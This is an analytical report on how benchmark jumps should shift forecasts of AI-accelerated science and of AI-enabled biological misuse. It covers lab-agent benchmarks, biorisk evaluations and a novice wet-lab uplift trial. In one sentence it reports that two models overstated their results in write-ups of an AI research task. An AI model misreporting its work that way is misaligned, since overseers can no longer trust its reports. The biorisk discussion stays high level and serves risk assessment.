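| 2022 tournament: gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| 2025 survey: RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
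| 2025 survey: FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| 2025 survey: OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| 2025 survey: Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 2025 survey: SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| 2026 panel: longest time horizon at 80% success by year-end | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8 | Probably too slow |

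The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3 while the 2025 survey was open, so some respondents knew that the score had already jumped to 24%. Cotra, who answered before the announcement, forecast too low a score on FrontierMath and too high a score on nearly every other benchmark.

Epoch AI gives two likely reasons for the miss on Cybench. Some respondents assumed the test was hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that would suggest dangerous hacking skills. Biology scores are similarly difficult to forecast because they depend partly on which models outsiders can test and which tasks those models refuse.

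Looking at earlier trends would have helped. Across the 38 questions resolved so far in the 2022 tournament, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat a program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the program either. The comparison favored simple methods because many of the questions involved slow changes or unlikely events.

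When a forecast turns out too fast or too slow, the AI Futures Project rescales the remaining timeline to match the observed pace. It estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and it stretched the rest of the scenario to match. At that pace, a milestone expected in 12 months would take about 18. This adjustment is useful if the cause of the delay is likely to continue, but a narrow benchmark that stalls because of one missing skill may later catch up in a single release.

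By August 2026, Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted in January. Math was well ahead, games were somewhat ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Cotra was wary of automatically raising the probability of more extreme events, partly because tasks chosen for being easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Benchmark tasks have the same bias because a program has to be able to grade them.

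Skill at predicting scores may also be a poor guide to risk. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term dangers. Respondents to the 2025 survey were fairly accurate on benchmarks, but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

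These records mostly cover math, coding and general computer use. Benchmarks for a single laboratory technique have shorter histories and change versions more often, so forecasts for them should probably have wider ranges.

### A checklist with triggers

A forecaster who decides what counts as a jump after seeing the score can make almost any result fit an existing view. The choice of scale adds to the problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may show that one model is better than another but not by how much. By deciding in advance what counts as a jump, forecasters avoid having to judge how dramatic a rise looks on a chart.

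Suppose again that a forecaster starts at 20% for complete single-cell studies. They might set an upward trigger if models from two developers each pass 65% of a fixed set of new long tasks, with the harness unchanged. They might set a downward trigger if three successive releases show no gain beyond the margin of error, even in a second harness. With likelihood ratios of 3 and 0.5, these events would move the forecast to 43% and 11%, respectively. If neither event happened by the review date, and that was equally likely whether or not the forecast was going to come true, the forecast would stay at 20%.

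Before changing a probability because of a benchmark score, a forecaster should:

1. Write down the hypothesis, the deadline and the current probability.
2. Set the triggers, their likelihood ratios and a review date before the results appear.
3. Check that the change exceeds noise and that the tasks, graders and harness stayed the same.
4. Estimate how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false, including every other plausible cause.
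5. Update for general progress first, then count only what the narrow score adds.
6. After a stall, find out whether the failed tasks were valid, how much effort the testers made and whether other developers' models failed in the same way.
7. Compare the new forecast with a simple extension of the trend and with the median of several people's forecasts.

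## Should these scores change estimates of when AI speeds up science?

A jump on an assay benchmark should bring forward forecasts of when agents can take over routine data analysis. It should have much less effect on forecasts of when AI will speed up discoveries or treatments, because agents are weaker at several other stages of research.

### From one analysis step to a field's output

Suppose a laboratory suspects that one type of cell causes scarring in injured kidneys. An agent can do a single analysis step, such as grouping the cells in a tissue sample, or carry out the whole study and conclude that a particular cell type causes the scarring. Someone then has to choose an experiment that could disprove the conclusion, such as removing those cells in mice, and the experiment may take months. The finding speeds up the field only if other laboratories can confirm and use it.

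SpatialBench, scBench and EpiBench cover single steps, and BixBench3 covers whole studies. Benchmarks that test how agents choose experiments are newer. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) notes that most science benchmarks fix the data before the agent starts. In its tasks, agents spend a budget on experiments and receive results based on published laboratory measurements. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), agents design experiments in 52 tasks, and a second AI agent works out the readings from a real laboratory's records.

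Two benchmarks from November 2026 involve laboratory work. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench tests whether agents can interpret raw results, and AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) connects models to automated laboratories.

No benchmark measures a field's scientific output. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) warns that a high score on that test shows ability at realistic tasks but does not directly measure research impact. OpenAI thinks it will take longer-term studies of working laboratories to find out whether AI accelerates discovery.

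### How much time faster analysis saves

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one stage of a process. If analysis takes a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else stays the same:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If analysis takes a quarter of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.75 + 0.025), or 1.29. A 12-month project would take 9.3 months. Even instant analysis would leave nine months of other work. The first tenfold improvement would save 2.7 months, and a second would save about eight more days.

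The result depends heavily on the share of time that analysis takes:

| Share of project spent on analysis | Speed-up if analysis is ten times faster | Speed-up if analysis is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 |

A drug program with years of clinical trials is closer to the top row, and a group that reanalyzes public data is closer to the bottom.

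These figures assume the agent's answers are right. Suppose instead that the agent takes 10% of the analyst's usual time, the analyst spends another 20% checking the result, and the analyst redoes the whole analysis whenever the result is wrong. If analysis takes up a quarter of the project, a 60% pass rate speeds the project up by a factor of 1.08, and a 90% pass rate by 1.18. This 30-point jump, larger than most in the published record, would therefore shorten a 12-month project by about four weeks. The saving would be smaller if the analyst missed some of the errors.

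The assumed checking time is realistic. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, published in September 2026. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

The formula can also understate the benefit, because it describes the length of one project and leaves out any backlog of data waiting for analysis. If a laboratory produces 15 datasets a year and can analyze only 10, faster analysis could raise its output by half. Output would not rise at a laboratory that can already analyze all the data it produces.

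In its GeneBench-Pro announcement, OpenAI argues that progress in genomics is increasingly limited by the analysis needed to turn data into usable findings, because sequencing has become far cheaper and large collections now link DNA to health records. This matters for medicine because drugs are more likely to win approval when genetic evidence supports how they work.

The survey suggests that many scientists have the opposite problem. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Still, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats testing AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck. In a laboratory with that problem, a better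 analysis agent would mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

Choosing better experiments could save far more time than analyzing results faster. If better choices cut a project from four rounds of experiments to two, it takes half as long, a speed-up of 2 times. If analysis takes a quarter of the project's time, making it instant gives a speed-up of only 1.33 times.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

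Agents often notice problems in their data but fail to change the analysis. Li and Ho call this the "notice-act" gap and found it by reading selected GeneBench-Pro runs from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one problem, the agent must estimate how a gene variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. Some fragments give misleading readings because the variant interferes with the measurement. GPT-5.5 removed faulty calibration runs and corrected for differences between plates, then averaged all six fragments. Sol made similar corrections but left out two fragments because they responded to the variant differently from the rest.

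Li and Ho conclude that stronger models improved less at spotting such clues than at using them to choose a method. The evidence is only suggestive because they selected the runs and relied on the models' own accounts of their reasoning. It can't show how often this gap causes failures.

Each GeneBench-Pro problem has 3 to 13 decision points (median 6) where a plausible wrong choice changes the answer. If a problem had six independent, equally hard decisions, GPT-5.5's pass rate of 12.0% would mean getting each one right about 70% of the time, and Sol's 28.7% would mean about 81%. A 90% pass rate would require more than 98% on each decision, so an agent can improve a great deal and still be too unreliable to work alone.

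The potential savings are large. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, which costs at least $4,000 at $200 an hour, while an agent's attempt costs several dollars. In June OpenAI thought the benchmark might saturate by the end of the year. But Li and Ho acknowledge that their simulated problems are smaller, more regular and better documented than real studies. An expert may also need many of those 20 to 40 hours to check an agent's answer.

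### Choosing the next experiment

LabBench directly tests the choice of experiment. Reilly and colleagues at Gamow Labs, which sells such tasks to AI developers, built the benchmark from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records that existed when the laboratory made its decision, and the score depends on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

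Five agents tried each task once. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 scored highest, at about 41%, with margins of error of 7 or 8 points. The agents were better at interpreting earlier experiments than at planning new ones. Overall, they met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but 21% of those about choosing or ranking options. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

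In one task, a compound that kills cells also triggers an early burst of activity in a signaling pathway called NF-κB. This activity might cause the deaths or merely accompany them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a correlate, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20 criteria.

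Another task concerns an enzyme that cuts DNA into pieces for sequencing. All five agents chose the conditions that gave the larger typical fragment and ignored signs that much of the DNA remained uncut. After a hint to judge the whole range of fragment sizes, Astra made the same choice as the laboratory.

Reilly and colleagues tried hints of this kind on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, and Astra then got all five right. They tested no other agent and ran each hint only once. Astra might have got some of these decisions right on a second attempt without a hint, but luck is unlikely to explain all five.

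Astra had the biological knowledge but did not identify which part of it mattered, and that judgment is much of what makes a good experimentalist. A scientist who can write the hint has already worked out most of what matters, so the result is more encouraging for a scientist working with an agent than for an agent working alone.

The scoring rewards agreement with one laboratory's choice of experiment, even though another experiment might have been just as good. A better test would run both the agent's choice and the laboratory's and compare what each revealed, but that would take weeks and use up materials.

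### Reading results and running experiments

Laboratories also produce messier evidence than a table of gene readings. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from the polished images in scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. BioBasicsBench has 100 routine tasks involving raw experimental data. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech reports in *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), which covers both new benchmarks, that OpenAI developed the tasks with Ligo, an enzyme-design company.

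GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. This 23-point jump is larger than the margin of error of about 13 points that the strict test used earlier in this report would give. It shows that progress extends beyond data that arrive as clean tables.

Astra still made mistakes that would spoil an experiment. In one task, it correctly saw two patterns in a test of bacterial colonies but matched them to the wrong samples and picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that higher scores do not mean the models can make reliable judgments in a laboratory.

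AISLE goes further by having seven models run 4,079 physical experiments in two automated laboratories. The models proposed recipes, machines mixed them and sensors returned the results. In the main tasks, the models usually had 12 rounds to find a mixture with a target color.

DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 on the real equipment. None of the 54 runs on the hardest recipes, which had eight ingredients, met the standard. A forecaster who had seen only the simulated score would have badly overestimated how useful the model was in that laboratory.

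Here too, a model noticed a problem but did not adjust for it at first. The testers introduced a hidden error into the liquid-handling equipment partway through some runs. In one, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that the system had changed, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change and did not recover until the last round. Overall, the models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 runs that the error affected.

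The researchers chose these simple experiments because they were cheap, quick and easy to repeat. Biology is often harder to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much more difficult.

AI models have improved laboratory methods under favorable conditions. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 devised changes that made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a system that paired the model with an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. According to DeepTech, over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 recipes for making protein without living cells and cut the cost by about 40% from the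 previous best.

Both projects had a measurable target and a fast way to test each change. They are good evidence that AI can improve laboratory methods when those conditions hold, but an improved method doesn't shorten every project that uses it. A laboratory gains little from a method that produces 79 times as many correct copies of a gene if it needs only one and can already make it.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in biology. A program can check a candidate solution to a mathematical problem almost for free, so an AI system can try huge numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it answers only part of the question.

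### Can agents do open-ended research?

The most direct tests come from research on AI itself. AI experiments run on computers, so an agent can carry out a whole cycle of research without waiting for cells to grow.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

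Other tests had less favorable results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

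In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These findings are compatible because TasteVal measures how well a model searches for an answer once someone has defined the problem, while the other studies required a new method or a conclusion that experts would accept. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that did badly in Epoch AI's test, so some of the difference may be due to progress. All three studies used few tasks.

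Opus 5.5's results on LabBench suggest that skill at choosing AI experiments may carry over poorly to biology. The model beat experts at choosing AI experiments on TasteVal, but no agent on LabBench, including Opus 5.5, met more than 9% of the criteria for experiment design. The gap may be exaggerated, because TasteVal gives credit for good results, while LabBench gives credit for matching a past decision. Still, a real gap is plausible, because AI developers can get far more feedback from AI experiments than from biology laboratories.

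If the skill did carry over, a model that needed 2.3 times fewer rounds of experiments could shorten a project by more than a quarter. Better analysis could not save more than a quarter if analysis takes only that share of the time. A jump on LabBench would therefore be stronger evidence about the pace of biology than an equal jump on scBench.

### The enzyme system that two groups found

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted into a tool for editing genes. This could be an example of AI doing biology on its own.

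CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times*, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

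If Anthropic's account is right, agents took less than a day to reach a finding that specialists were also pursuing, which is impressive even though the agents were second. If people steered the agents toward the right databases or enzyme families, the case still shows that AI can help experts search faster, but it is little evidence that agents can choose research questions. Publishing the full instructions and the search record would help settle which account is closer to the truth.

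The function of the enzyme system was still unknown in early October. Agents could do the search on a computer, but finding out what the enzymes do requires experiments. At best, the agents shortened one stage of the project, and the other stages remained.

### Two views of the pace

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

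Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark score because it concerns the pace of actual work. AI research also avoids many of biology's delays. If AI research accelerates, better models would soon be available to every other field, and those models might help with several stages of research at once, including the choice of experiments. A bottleneck calculation based on speeding up only one stage would then be far too pessimistic.

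The weak points are the reliance on one laboratory and the extrapolation from AI research to other sciences. A model much better than today's could choose better experiments and design better robots, but it would still have to wait for many experiments and trials to finish.

Kapoor, who helped develop CORE-Bench, takes a different view with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They also expect AI to improve rapidly and consider it transformative, but they think changes in people's habits and organizations will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

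Much of the evidence from biology fits this view. Agents do better at interpreting results than at choosing experiments, and scientists report growing backlogs of untested ideas. Laboratories, regulators and funders would have to change how they work to clear those backlogs. But the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks may not last. TasteVal found rapid improvement at open-ended AI research. Organizations can also move faster when the rewards are large enough.

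Other forecasters also disagree. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its recent progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month. None of these is a forecast of when new treatments will arrive faster, and someone could accept the earliest date and still expect patients to wait years to benefit.

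### What an assay jump adds to either view

A jump on an assay benchmark does little to settle this disagreement, because both views predict it. Kapoor and colleagues describe a gap between checkable tasks and other tasks, and these benchmarks test the checkable kind.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the two views are equally likely. They might give a jump on scBench in the next six months a 60% chance if the AI Futures Project is right and a 55% chance if Kapoor and colleagues are. The likelihood ratio would be 1.09, so seeing the jump would raise the probability of the AI Futures view from 50% to 52%. For a jump in choosing experiments on new LabBench tasks without hints, the chances might be 50% and 20%. Seeing that jump instead would raise the probability from 50% to 71%. These numbers are invented, but the second jump would be much stronger evidence because the two views disagree about open-ended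 work.

A long plateau could change these estimates more than a jump. If AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, it should pass nearly all the sound tasks on SpatialBench Verified, since at least one human expert has passed each of them. If the best models were still failing a fifth of those tasks at the end of 2027, with good harnesses and valid graders, that would be strong evidence that AI had not reached that milestone. It would be weaker evidence about how well AI can do AI research, because developers may have put much more effort into that.

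Forecasters should estimate three dates separately: when agents can do routine analyses without an expert redoing them, when typical projects finish sooner, and when a field produces confirmed findings faster. A large jump on a verified assay benchmark is good evidence about the first date if it holds up on new tasks. How much it should change the second estimate depends on how much of a project's time goes to analysis and how much checking remains. The time saved will often be a matter of weeks in a year-long project. The third estimate should barely change unless analysis was holding the field back.

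Evidence from laboratories would change estimates of the later dates more than these scores would. A research institute could give agents to a random half of its projects and measure the time from the first question to a confirmed result, counting failed experiments and time spent checking. If the projects with agents finished much sooner, a forecaster could bring the second date forward even if scores on every assay benchmark had stopped rising.

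## Should these scores change estimates of when misuse becomes easier?

A jump on an assay benchmark should barely change estimates of when AI will make biological misuse easier, because analyzing laboratory data is at most a small part of the work needed to cause harm. Tests of dual-use biology are more relevant, but models with high scores on them have not yet given inexperienced people a large, proven advantage in a real laboratory.

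### Why data analysis is weak evidence

Misusing biology requires the intent to do harm, the right materials and equipment, and enough manual skill to use them. It also requires a way past safeguards, such as AI models that refuse dangerous requests and suppliers that check their customers. An agent that groups the cells in a kidney dataset provides none of these.

Suppose misuse requires several stages, each with an independent chance of success, and a person working without AI would complete one of them with probability q. Perfect AI help at that stage multiplies the person's overall chance of success by:

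1 ÷ q

Perfect help with a stage multiplies a person's overall chance of success by only 1.11 if they already had a 90% chance of completing that stage, but by 10 if they had a 10% chance. A forecaster therefore needs to know which stages stop people, and an assay benchmark doesn't measure that. This calculation also leaves out people who would never have tried without AI.

A higher score on scBench may still reflect general ability that would help someone plan or troubleshoot, but a forecaster who has already accounted for general progress should adjust their estimate very little because of it.

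### What biorisk tests can rule out

AI developers also use tests aimed more directly at biological risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) examined the published evaluations of eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the public question sets, models scored below expert level in early 2023 and near-perfectly by mid-2025.

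Ho and Berg argue that low scores on these tests are reassuring, because a model that fails basic questions probably can't guide anyone through the harder real work. They consider high scores ambiguous, since a model that passes may still be little help in practice.

In an invented example, a model that could seriously help an amateur has a 95% chance of passing a test, and a model that couldn't has a 40% chance. If a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that a new model could help, a pass raises it to 37% and a failure lowers it to 2%. Once current models find the test so easy that even an unhelpful one has a 95% chance of passing, a pass leaves the probability at 20%.

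Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was more informative than the others. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments, often with images, and its writers chose questions whose answers people could not find online. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. In mid-2025, the VCT was the only one of the three most common tests that models had not largely saturated. But Ho and Berg were reluctant to infer a real-world advantage from a question-and-answer test.

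By September 2026, Anthropic had reported VCT scores of 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. The models still have room to improve, but all three score more than twice as high as the experts, so comparing them with experts no longer distinguishes between them. Small differences between the scores are also unreliable. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test, and on the old version Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 59% to 56%.

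Many other evaluations are hard for outsiders to interpret because developers publish little about them. Ho and Berg cite an Anthropic trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic did not explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Developers have good reason to withhold dangerous details, but they could publish the range of a score without revealing any.

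Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but could not rule it out either. They noted that the tests mostly missed two barriers, hands-on skill and access to laboratories. The gap remained more than a year later, when *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) announced a preprint on how far these tests are from estimating real-world risk.

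### A risk estimate tied to a test result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people in advance how much particular AI capabilities would matter. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for several scenarios. The median expert's answers included:

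| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to reach the VCT result after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, then measured AI performance and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that result by April 2025.

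This is the clearest case of forecasters tying a benchmark result to a risk estimate before they knew the result. Anyone who accepted the median expert's figures should have raised their estimate fivefold when the o3 result came out.

The low baseline makes sense given when participants expected the result. An overall forecast should be the average of the forecasts with and without the capability, weighted by the probability of each case. If the risk is 1.5% with the capability, an overall risk of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance that the capability arrives in time. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly, but the figures fit a group that thought early success was unlikely.

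The fivefold increase is also open to doubt because the median expert gave a higher risk if AI did well on a test than if it had actually enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. This is perhaps because AI as good as top virologists might also help skilled people, who could do more damage than novices. Participants may also have assumed that AI able to match top virologists so early would be far more capable in other ways. If so, much of the extra risk came from assuming rapid progress, not from the VCT itself.

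A second survey by the institute suggests that forecasters did not treat the o3 result as a fivefold increase in danger. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the responses of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. They were surveyed months after o3 had matched virologists' performance, yet their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have known about the o3 result.

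### Novices in a real laboratory

A randomized trial can directly test whether AI helps people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without AI. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, which consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

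Both groups could search the internet, and one group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training and the goals of each task. Three core tasks modeled the work of producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
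| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, from all tasks combined | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The main result shows no sign of uplift, but it is imprecise because it rests on only nine successes. The interval includes both a fourfold reduction in success and an increase of more than two and a half times. A trial of this size would probably not have detected a true doubling of the success rate with AI. The results are much stronger evidence against a fivefold increase.

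Other measures favored AI. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The combined estimate of 1.42 implies a probability of about 86% that AI helped, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

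AI helps novices much more on tasks they can do at a computer. In another 2026 trial, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on a range of biology tasks as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they still did worse than the models working alone. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it, even on tasks that require no laboratory work.

Active Site's results surprised the forecasters. Parry and colleagues had asked the 77 respondents to predict how many participants in each group would complete the core tasks:

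| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard basic tasks are for beginners. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

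The respondents also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median risk estimate in that case was 0.7%. This is a smaller increase than the experts in the earlier study attached to the VCT, even though a trial of people is far more direct evidence than a question-and-answer test. The groups were different, so no one was necessarily inconsistent, but the comparison is another reason to treat the 1.5% figure cautiously.

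### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

Novices in the trial may have failed partly because they lacked skills that people learn only at the laboratory bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice from the models also contributed. Their team at SecureBio and the research organization RAND compared the participants' conversations with the models to laboratory notebooks.

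They looked closely at one core task, which began with a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got far enough to request materials asked for the right ones. But many also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original figures imply. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

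Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and respond better to badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. Their findings also mean that progress on computer-based biology can affect risk when a computer-based step stops people. This is the best argument for giving narrow scores some weight, but it applies only if the benchmark tests that step, and analyzing spatial data is a different step.

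Other SecureBio scientists think people rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest form of misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is useful evidence about what novices can learn but doesn't replace testing them. In the trial, more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, yet fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks.

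The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with AI. Participants received a working laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker might spend much longer. Participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for help with troubleshooting. The trial included only novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a team of experts.

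Trial results also go out of date quickly. One of the study's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. Setting it up took four people more than a year. The study cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so money is less of an obstacle than time and skilled staff. The co-author proposes running a trial about twice a year to check what scores on the faster benchmarks mean.

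Forecasters expected only modest progress in such trials. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models avoid. Repeating the trial with current models would help forecasters far more than another score on any benchmark.

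### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

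Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says nobody can be fully confident about this. The model scored far above the 22.1% that Anthropic considers notable on VCT, and its scores of 81% and 87% on two long virology tasks passed the 80% mark. Anthropic plans to drop a third automated test because it doubts that the results reflect real biological success. The benchmarks therefore can't rule out CB-1, so Anthropic applies safeguards, including conversation filters, access controls and protection against model theft.

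Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, even though it did very well on a narrow scientific benchmark. The task, from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, involves predicting a measured property of RNA sequences and designing better ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic considers success at this task necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences.

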